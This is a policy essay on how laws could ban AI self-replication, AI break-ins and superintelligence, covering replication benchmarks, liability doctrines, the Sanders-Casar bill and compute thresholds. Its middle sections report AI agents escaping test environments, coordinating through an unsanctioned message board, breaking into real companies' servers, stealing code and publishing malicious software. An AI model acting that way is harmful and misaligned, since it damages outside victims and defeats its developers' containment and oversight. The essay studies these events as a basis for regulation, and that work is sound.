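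3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims rather than prohibitions, and none of them mentions replication. A regulator could check whether a developer had reported an incident, but could hardly prove that it had failed to make AI a force for good. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those may be more specific. Britain will need support from the governments that backed the light-touch approach in September.

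### Three wordings of a replication ban

*Autonomous replication* means an AI system copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running there without human approval. Legislators could ban the ability to do this, the act itself, or the failure to prevent it, and who breaks the law depends on which they ban.

| Wording | Who breaks the law | When | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system may be able to replicate | The developer | When the model gains the ability, perhaps before anyone notices | Tests of the model |
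| No system may replicate without approval | Unclear, unless the law names the developer, operator or user | When an unapproved copy starts running | Records of the copy, and no record of approval |
| No developer may fail to prevent replication | The developer | When a copy starts running or, in another version, when safeguards are inadequate | The copy and its origin, or expert evidence about the safeguards |

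The Beijing statement and the campaign's example are both close to the first wording. That wording lets a regulator act earliest, because no model has to escape first. A model that copies itself in a test clearly has the ability, but a failed test doesn't rule it out, because the model may succeed next month with better tools. The ability also depends on the model's surroundings, since a model can only copy files it has access to.

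The World Economic Forum paper uses something like the second wording: AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. An AI system cannot pay a fine, so a law would have to make a person or company liable. It would also have to say who can approve copying. If any user can, a criminal who tells a downloaded model to spread has approved every copy. If only the developer can, a university would need the developer's permission before letting an open-weight model install itself on a second machine.

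The third wording makes the developer the defendant. In the simpler version, the developer is guilty whenever a copy escapes, however careful the developer was. This is easy to prove but punishes developers for bad luck. In the other version, a regulator has to show that the safeguards were inadequate but doesn't have to wait for an escape. This is much like the EU's new rule on image generators that can produce fake nudes. Both versions are hard on developers of open-weight models, for the same reason that strict liability is.

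### Backups, scaling and agents that start agents

Running an AI service involves a lot of copying. An engineer may schedule a program to copy a model's files to a second data centre every night. The model takes no part in this, and the backup does not run, so all three wordings should allow it. But if an AI agent manages the company's servers and makes the backup, the first wording would forbid the agent, because it can copy the files of the model it runs on.

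Automatic scaling is a harder case. Software starts more copies of a model on more servers when demand rises and shuts copies down when demand falls. A popular service might start thousands of copies in a day, with no human approving each one. If "explicit human approval" means approval of every copy, the second wording would outlaw normal service. If one general instruction is enough, a developer could approve all future copies at once, and the ban would forbid very little.

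Agents that start other agents are a harder case still, because here the AI system does decide to make copies. A coding agent might divide a large job among ten more agents that run the same model, without anyone choosing the number. Read literally, the second wording covers this. Yet the ten new agents run on the provider's own servers and stop when the customer cancels the job.

The feared case differs from all of these because nobody responsible for the system can find and stop every copy. A better wording would make a model's operator liable if a copy starts running, without the operator's permission, on computers the operator has no right to use or cannot shut down. This combines the act from the second wording with the definite defendant from the third. A regulator would have to prove where the copy ran and who had been running the original, but not harm or intent. Ordinary backups,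 scaling and helper agents would remain legal.

The World Economic Forum paper has three criteria for a workable red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable (*clarity*), a violation should be a severe harm that almost everyone condemns (*obvious unacceptability*), and the line should apply the same way everywhere and at all times (*universality*). A ban on the ability does poorly on the first two, because whether a model appears to have the ability depends on the test, and a model that never uses it has not hurt anyone. People who expect the first escape to be irreversible would reply that waiting until a model acts is too late. This is a serious argument for banning some abilities, but this ability would still be hard to measure.

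A ban on uncontrolled copies does better because investigators can establish whether a copy was running on a stranger's server, and few people would defend letting one run there. Every version has the problem that a developer can move to a country without the ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes to deal with this through a treaty, national laws and an international inspection body modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

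The ban on autonomous replication would not cover an agent that does damage on other people's computers without copying itself there, so a government worried about loss of control would also need a rule on break-ins.

### What tests show about replication

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had crossed the replication red line. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B software tools for operating a computer and told each to replicate itself without further help. A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

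With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The task was also much easier than escaping onto the internet. Both models are open-weight and their files were within reach, so they did not have to steal anything, and they did not have to pay for a computer or hide from anyone. The models crossed the red line under the first wording, which forbids the ability to replicate, but not under the second, which would allow the copies because the researchers had asked for them.

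In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which breaks replication into four parts: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of the model's files, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, and the institute tested five models on them. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. When the institute counted only the hardest tasks, it scored above 50% on nine. The models often failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves.

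These scores measure whether a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which is a generous test. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing. Scoring the parts separately can also make the whole task look easier than it is. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But an escaped system could keep trying, and many copies could try at once.

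The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which the median expert expected AI systems to be able to spread across the internet by themselves in 2027.

In 2026, some of the most informative evidence came from accidents. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Getting onto someone else's computer is one step in replication, and the agents did it against a real company's defences. But running code on a server is not the same as installing a copy of the model there. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*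 (2026) that it found no case of Claude copying itself out of the test in the first three of its own incidents.

Anthropic then tested its models' willingness to do such things, as distinct from their ability. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet. A ban on the ability would treat all three models alike if they were equally skilled, while under a ban on the act, developers would gain from making their models less willing.

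### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from a test (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents also took private code from Hugging Face.

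The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three break-ins. It found a fourth in August. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it real access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. A third stopped when it identified its target as real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of an older model.

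The table shows how four kinds of law would apply to these events. The first is a hypothetical rule that would make a company liable if an AI agent it runs enters a computer without permission.

| Kind of law | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases | Who would be liable | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unauthorised access by AI | Yes | Yes | The company running the agents | Once someone discovers the access and traces it: days for OpenAI, up to about seven months for Anthropic |
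| Computer-crime law requiring intent | Doubtful | Very unlikely | Whoever knowingly caused the access | No charges 12 weeks after OpenAI's admission |
| Strict liability | Yes, for proven losses | Yes, for proven losses | The developer, perhaps with its testing partner | After a settlement or a lawsuit |
| Catastrophic-risk threshold | No | No | Nobody | Not at all |

### A ban on unauthorised access

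The ban would have been easy to apply to OpenAI, and the authorities could have issued a fine that week. Hugging Face could show that something had entered its servers without permission, and OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

In Anthropic's case, the delay would have come from discovering the break-ins late. The earliest of the first three happened in April, but Anthropic did not notice any of them until late July, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed. A ban cannot work quickly if neither the company nor the victim knows it has been broken, so it would also need to require companies to monitor tests and report what they find. It should probably also reduce the fine for companies that report themselves, because otherwise a company that searches 141,006 old records is mainly collecting evidence against itself.

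Red lines on hacking differ in what they would have covered. The World Economic Forum version forbids AI systems to break into computers, which would have covered all five events. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests banning the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. That would probably have covered none of them, because the companies were testing the agents rather than releasing them. The IDAIS version forbids systems that can carry out attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", so a regulator would have to prove that a system could cause that much harm.

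Whether a ban on break-ins is too broad depends mostly on what "unauthorised" means. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its software kept shopping on Amazon for users after Amazon told the company to stop. A court blocked the software, but in August the Ninth Circuit rejected that order, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). If a website owner's objection were enough to make access unauthorised, a flat ban could outlaw useful shopping agents. Legislators could instead limit the ban to agents that get past a password or similar barrier. But some of the systems that Claude entered had no login, so the narrower ban might have missed part of what Claude did.

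Another approach is to regulate the tests. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents in September (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Under a rule against running hacking tests on machines connected to the internet, all four of Anthropic's cases would have been violations before Claude touched anyone's computer. The rule would have been less useful against OpenAI, whose agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

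Even this rule would be too broad. In another incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). That test went wrong, but researchers sometimes need a realistic environment to find out what a model will do.

### A computer-crime law that requires intent

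The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, has the opposite problem. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Anthropic's staff thought Claude had no internet connection, so they could not have known that it was entering other people's systems.

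OpenAI is more exposed, because it had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But that change also adds the missing element, intention, because courts can attribute an employee's intention to the company. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks it would be hard to do the same with an agent's (Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

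Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company could plead ignorance, because after several break-ins every developer knows what its agents can do. This is a good argument for recklessness but a weaker one for intent, since a developer can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that a particular agent is about to. Another former prosecutor told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported on 13 October that nobody had filed criminal charges, though California's attorney general had begun an inquiry.

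According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity ruling that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the statute. With a shopping agent, that person might be the customer who asked for the purchase, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face.

Even if the agent's state of mind mattered, a court would struggle to establish it. In July Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to misread signs that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic needed weeks of research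 to revise its view, so a jury would find the question very hard.

A civil suit may test a similar law sooner. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). LASST relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

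The new law removes a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone else to. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). LASST may also have trouble because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

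The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make it easier to hold developers liable. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both companies were testing their models' hacking skills, so it would be easy to prove that they knew or should have known. The dispute would then be over whether their precautions were reasonable, as in a negligence case. Anthropic has said that checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring them live would have helped, which a prosecutor could use against it. Operators would instead be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. But Congress cannot make past conduct a crime, so the bill's criminal penalties would apply only to future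 break-ins.

### Strict liability and catastrophic risk

Strict liability fits the incidents better than the intent test. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in, which OpenAI has admitted, and what the damage cost. The costs would include investigating the attack, replacing stolen passwords and rebuilding servers. A statute would need to cover them explicitly, because American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in accident cases.

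This approach would particularly help Anthropic's victims. Anthropic says the faulty setup resulted from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment. In a negligence suit, each company could blame the other. Under strict liability, a victim could collect from Anthropic without finding out which company made the mistake, and the two companies could divide the bill. Irregular might also be directly liable if the statute covered whoever operates the test.

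But the victims would first have to learn what had happened, and the payments would probably be small. A $2 million bill for cleaning up after a break-in (an invented figure) would hardly matter to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The incidents also matter mainly as warnings of something worse, and strict liability would not make developers pay for that larger risk unless courts adopted a scheme like Weil's punitive damages.

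Nobody would have been liable under a catastrophic-risk threshold, because the damage was far below it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not have stopped the tests without proving an imminent catastrophe. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator might be able to argue that OpenAI's agents met those conditions.

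A threshold can still be useful if an official can act on it quickly. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office). "Could cause" is much easier to prove than "imminent", and the department might have cited 700 agents attacking a company together as evidence, but an order would still have come after the break-in. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious records, which was also the day Lieu's office announced the bill.

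## Banning AI systems for what they could do

The Sanders-Casar bill, formally the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), would make some AI systems illegal because of what they can do, even if they never do it. It would apply earlier than a ban on break-ins, which applies only after an AI agent has entered somebody else's computer.

### What the bill forbids

The bill permanently bans *superintelligence*. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines this as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

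The first definition used to be broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person. The earlier wording might have outlawed Astra at once.

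The narrower wording is still hard to apply, because "most" depends on how someone divides human thought into tasks. Suppose a system beats people at every kind of programming and mathematics but at no kind of teaching or negotiation. It would count as superintelligent if 60 of the 100 tasks on an official's list came from programming and mathematics, but it would be legal if only 40 did.

The bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence if they display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill, as quoted by Reason, defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first two in the table come from Reason, and the next three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors gave as another example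 of a banned ability. The right-hand column gives invented borderline cases.

| Precursor trait | A borderline case |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A coding assistant that does a quarter of a laboratory's research work |
| Hacking into computers | A program that tests a bank's defences at the bank's request |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A chemistry tutor that explains how nerve agents affect the body |
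| Deceiving humans | A program that bluffs at poker |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent that edits its own saved instructions |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probably) | An agent that restarts itself after a crash |

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system, which matters because developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. The ban on possession could apply to a university that had downloaded an open-weight model, and the ban on funding to an investor who never saw the model.

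A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the system displays a trait and that the defendant recklessly or intentionally did one of the four forbidden acts. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A developer whose own tests had revealed the trait would find it hard to deny knowing the risk. A student who downloaded the same model without reading the tests would have a better defence.

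The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, they proposed the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

### Would it outlaw today's models?

Reason objects that the bill would criminalise the leading models already in use. It cites a September press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, and a model needs only one of them to be banned.

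The break-ins of 2026 make the claim about hacking easy to support, but the claim about research depends on how a court reads the bill. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that by August AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Reason thinks that "automate" plainly covers this. A defence lawyer could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, or at least most of it.

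The prosecutor could argue instead that the models "greatly accelerate" research. The bill doesn't quantify that phrase, but Anthropic's safety policy quantifies a similar one, "dramatically accelerated progress." According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold is a doubling of the earlier rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

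METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Requiring proof of a doubling would make the bill clearer, but it would not make the acceleration easier to measure. A prosecutor with METR's evidence could show that a doubling had probably happened, but could not prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

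Reason's conclusion holds even if the research trait is arguable, because the hacking trait is enough by itself. Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules and companies could apply for permission to continue. But a model that can hack would still be illegal after that, so for most of the leading models the pause would become a permanent ban unless their developers could remove the ability.

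### The sponsors' answers

The sponsors might not see this as a mistake. In their summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which implies that some existing models have them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also argues that the bill only holds companies to what they have promised. Meta and OpenAI had both said they would stop development if their technology became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023.

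Those promises were narrower than the bill. Each company said it would stop if its safeguards were inadequate, whereas the ban on precursors applies however good the safeguards are. A model that can hack but works only on a sealed network, under close supervision, would be consistent with the promises but illegal under the bill. The sponsors can reasonably reply that OpenAI also thought its test environment was sealed, and took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got out.

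Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. He also said that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulation in general, but it doesn't show why this list of traits is the right one.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two supporters of a ban, a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome. People can favour a ban on superintelligence while disagreeing about where the law should begin. Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors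 for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### The argument for naming precursors

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), an essay published on the forum LessWrong a year before the bill, gives the best answer to Reason's objection. It criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. If the law defines a forbidden system only by its final result, nobody can be sure that a system is forbidden until the disaster has happened. The law therefore has to name abilities that come earlier and make the disaster possible. The essay's examples are autonomous replication, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematic deception.

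By this argument, vagueness also matters more here than in ordinary criminal law. Courts can tolerate an unclear line between murder and manslaughter because a wrong verdict, however unjust, does not endanger everybody. If a ban on catastrophic AI is unclear, company lawyers will look for the most dangerous system they can still call legal. The essay compares this to the way multinationals avoid most of their taxes without breaking the law.

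Its model for a better ban is nuclear arms control, which uses numbers such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is useful but overstated, because these numbers do not set bans. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities to decide how much missing material would be serious, and Japan legally holds tonnes of plutonium under inspection. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. Officials use these numbers to decide when to look more closely or refuse a sale, which is a much milder consequence than 20 years in prison.

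A law can also limit plutonium by weight, but deception has no agreed unit. A legislature could forbid models that deceive testers in more than 5% of trials, but whether a model passed would depend on who wrote the trials. The six traits in the bill are the kind of early ability that the essay recommends naming in law, but the bill defines them less precisely than the essay recommends. The Montana speeding case suggests that American courts could object to this vagueness, since a developer cannot tell from the word "deceive" whether a poker program counts.

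A petition supporting the bill, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, relays the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that laws often cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Both points are correct, but the first is a better defence of licensing than of criminal penalties, because an expert agency can tell a developer beforehand whether its model is legal, while a jury can do so only afterwards.

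### Permanent and conditional bans

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Employees who disable a model's safeguards or kill switch would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system.

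*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes it from the partial automation already under way. The term usually means that the whole process runs without human intervention. At present, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so Khanna's ban would probably not cover today's models, though the first trait in the Sanders-Casar list might.

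The narrower ban is less overbroad but gives less warning. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, but if it is even roughly right, a law that waits for full self-improvement would leave officials very little time between the first violation and the outcome they fear. Casar has still moved towards the narrower approach. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against self-improvement for the next Congress, which he thought some Republicans might support. S. 5493, which will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, would be a poor model for the skinny bill's definition because it uses "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

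*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill that, like the American one, would ban superintelligent AI. On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute proposed an *AI Threat Prevention Act* that would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys powerful systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

| Ban | What it covers | How long it lasts | What would lift it |
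|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar, main ban | Superintelligence | Permanently | Repeal by Congress |
| Sanders-Casar, precursors | Systems with any of the six traits | The sponsors group it with the permanent ban | Repeal, or removing the trait from the system |
| Sanders-Casar, pause | Work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations | Temporarily | A fully staffed department and clear rules |
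| Khanna | Models that improve themselves or alter their own controls | Temporarily | Federal safeguards and the agency's approval |
| Future of Life Institute | The most dangerous systems outright; other powerful systems until tested | Depends on the system | Independent testing, for systems outside the outright ban |

A conditional ban can end without a new law, unlike the Delaney Clause, which went on banning dyes with trivial risks after scientists had learned to estimate those risks. But officials can shorten or prolong the ban by controlling whether its condition is met. A president who wanted AI companies to move quickly could end the pause by staffing the Sanders-Casar department within months and approving weak rules. Congress could extend the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, without voting for a permanent one. Khanna's version is harder to undo by accident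 or neglect, because the agency would have to approve the activity as well as write the rules.

These conditions all require institutions and procedures, which a government can create by a certain date, rather than proof that self-improving or superhuman AI is safe. Nobody knows when or whether researchers will learn to control such systems, so a ban that lasted until they did might never end. It would also be closer to the strong precautionary principle.

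### Counting operations

Unlike the rest of the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause depends on a number that investigators can check. Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and a compute threshold is based on a count of these operations, commonly made in one of two ways.

The first method uses the design of the model. A language model contains *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Sanders-Casar pause would cover this model, but a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would not.

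The second method calculates the total number of operations from the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a company runs them at 40% of that speed for 90 days. The total is about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An inspector can use electricity bills and records of chip use to compare this with the first figure, and ask the company to explain a large difference.

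Deciding which operations count as training is harder. Developers now improve a model after its first training run through reinforcement learning, in which they let it attempt millions of problems and reward the successful attempts. They may also use one model to write practice material, called synthetic data, for another. The EU's AI Act counts the computing used for synthetic data and later fine-tuning, and California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A law that counted only the first run would miss a growing share of training. Even the broader definitions leave out the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, although many models perform better when they have longer to reason.

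Neither common threshold marks a point where danger is known to begin. When European legislators agreed on 10<sup>25</sup> in December 2023, only a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, had probably reached it, so the number served to single out the leading models of the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10<sup>26</sup> for its main reporting requirement. No known model had reached that level, and the order was meant for the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California later adopted the same figure.

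### How the threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows what would happen to a fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> if that rate continued.

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed to match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> at the start | What a model just under the threshold would have needed at the start |
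|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

After three years, a developer could stay just below the threshold and still train a model that would have needed 216 times as much computing when the law passed. In about 15 months, a model that had needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the American figure, could fall under the European figure of 10<sup>25</sup>. Ordinary progress would be enough to cause this, even if no developer deliberately tried to stay below the threshold.

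One argument for thresholds is that the first model with a new ability usually comes from a company with a great deal of computing power, so the law would at least cover that model. Officials could then study it before cheaper copies arrived. This argument weakens as efficiency improves, because a leading developer may not need more computing power to advance the frontier. If the most capable model of the year took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a rule that applied only above 10<sup>26</sup> would not cover it.

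The Sanders-Casar bill's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would catch that model, which is a point in its favour. But the threshold would have to fall by a factor of six every year to stay as strict. After three years it would be 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, below the roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> that OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. Efficiency also varies between developers, so a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model from the most efficient ones would catch harmless models from everyone else. It would catch more of these harmless models each year as chips became cheaper.

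The two halves of the Sanders-Casar bill therefore fail in different ways. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model that forecasts the weather, and another uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train one that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. The pause would stop the weather model but not the hacking model. The list of traits would distinguish between them, but only after experts had tested both and a court had decided what counts as hacking. By then, the second company might have published its model for anyone to download.

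## How companies and AI systems get around each kind of law

A company that trains a hacking model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations may fall below a compute threshold by accident, because the model needed no more. Another company might plan its training to stop just short of the limit. Every bright-line prohibition carries this risk, since anyone who reads it can see what is still allowed. A harm-based standard has no such line, so people who want to escape it avoid learning about a danger, prolong the dispute over what caused the damage, or leave the liability with a company that cannot pay.

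### Drugs designed around a list

American drug law relies mainly on lists of controlled substances. Since the 1970s chemists have altered listed drugs just enough to make unlisted ones with similar effects, as Rannazzisi (2013), a senior official at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), told the Senate in *Statement of Joseph T. Rannazzisi*. In March 2011 the DEA banned five synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that imitate the active ingredient in cannabis. Shops then began selling new versions, with dubious laboratory reports as evidence that they contained none of the banned five. Forensic laboratories reported two different synthetic cannabinoids in 2009 and 56 in 2012.

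Congress had already passed a law against this tactic, the Analogue Act of 1986. Under the Act, courts treat an unlisted substance as banned if its structure and effect are substantially similar to those of a listed drug and the seller intends people to consume it. (Rannazzisi reads the Act as requiring both similarities, while the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2024) describes them as alternatives.) Sellers responded by labelling their packets "not for human consumption" and calling the contents incense, bath salts or snail repellent.

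The Act covers drugs not yet listed, but prosecutors have to prove the similarity again in every case, even if another jury has already accepted it for the same drug. Both sides call chemists, and Roll Call's *Law Enforcement Struggles to Prosecute on Synthetics* (2013) quotes a description of the trials as a "battle of experts". Prosecutors charged about 62 people between 1986 and 2011 and another 280 in the next two years or so, which suggests the law was usable once they made it a priority. Rannazzisi still called it "ineffective by itself" against so many new drugs.

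For chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl, the United States has returned to a bright-line ban and made it much wider. A DEA order in 2018 temporarily banned a whole class of chemicals defined by their structure, and Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Prosecutors do not have to prove what a drug in the class does, but the class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. Critics say that it includes some with no effect and leaves out dangerous opioids with other structures. The wider ban makes evasion harder but is more likely to cover harmless chemicals, and a chemist can still look for a drug outside the class.

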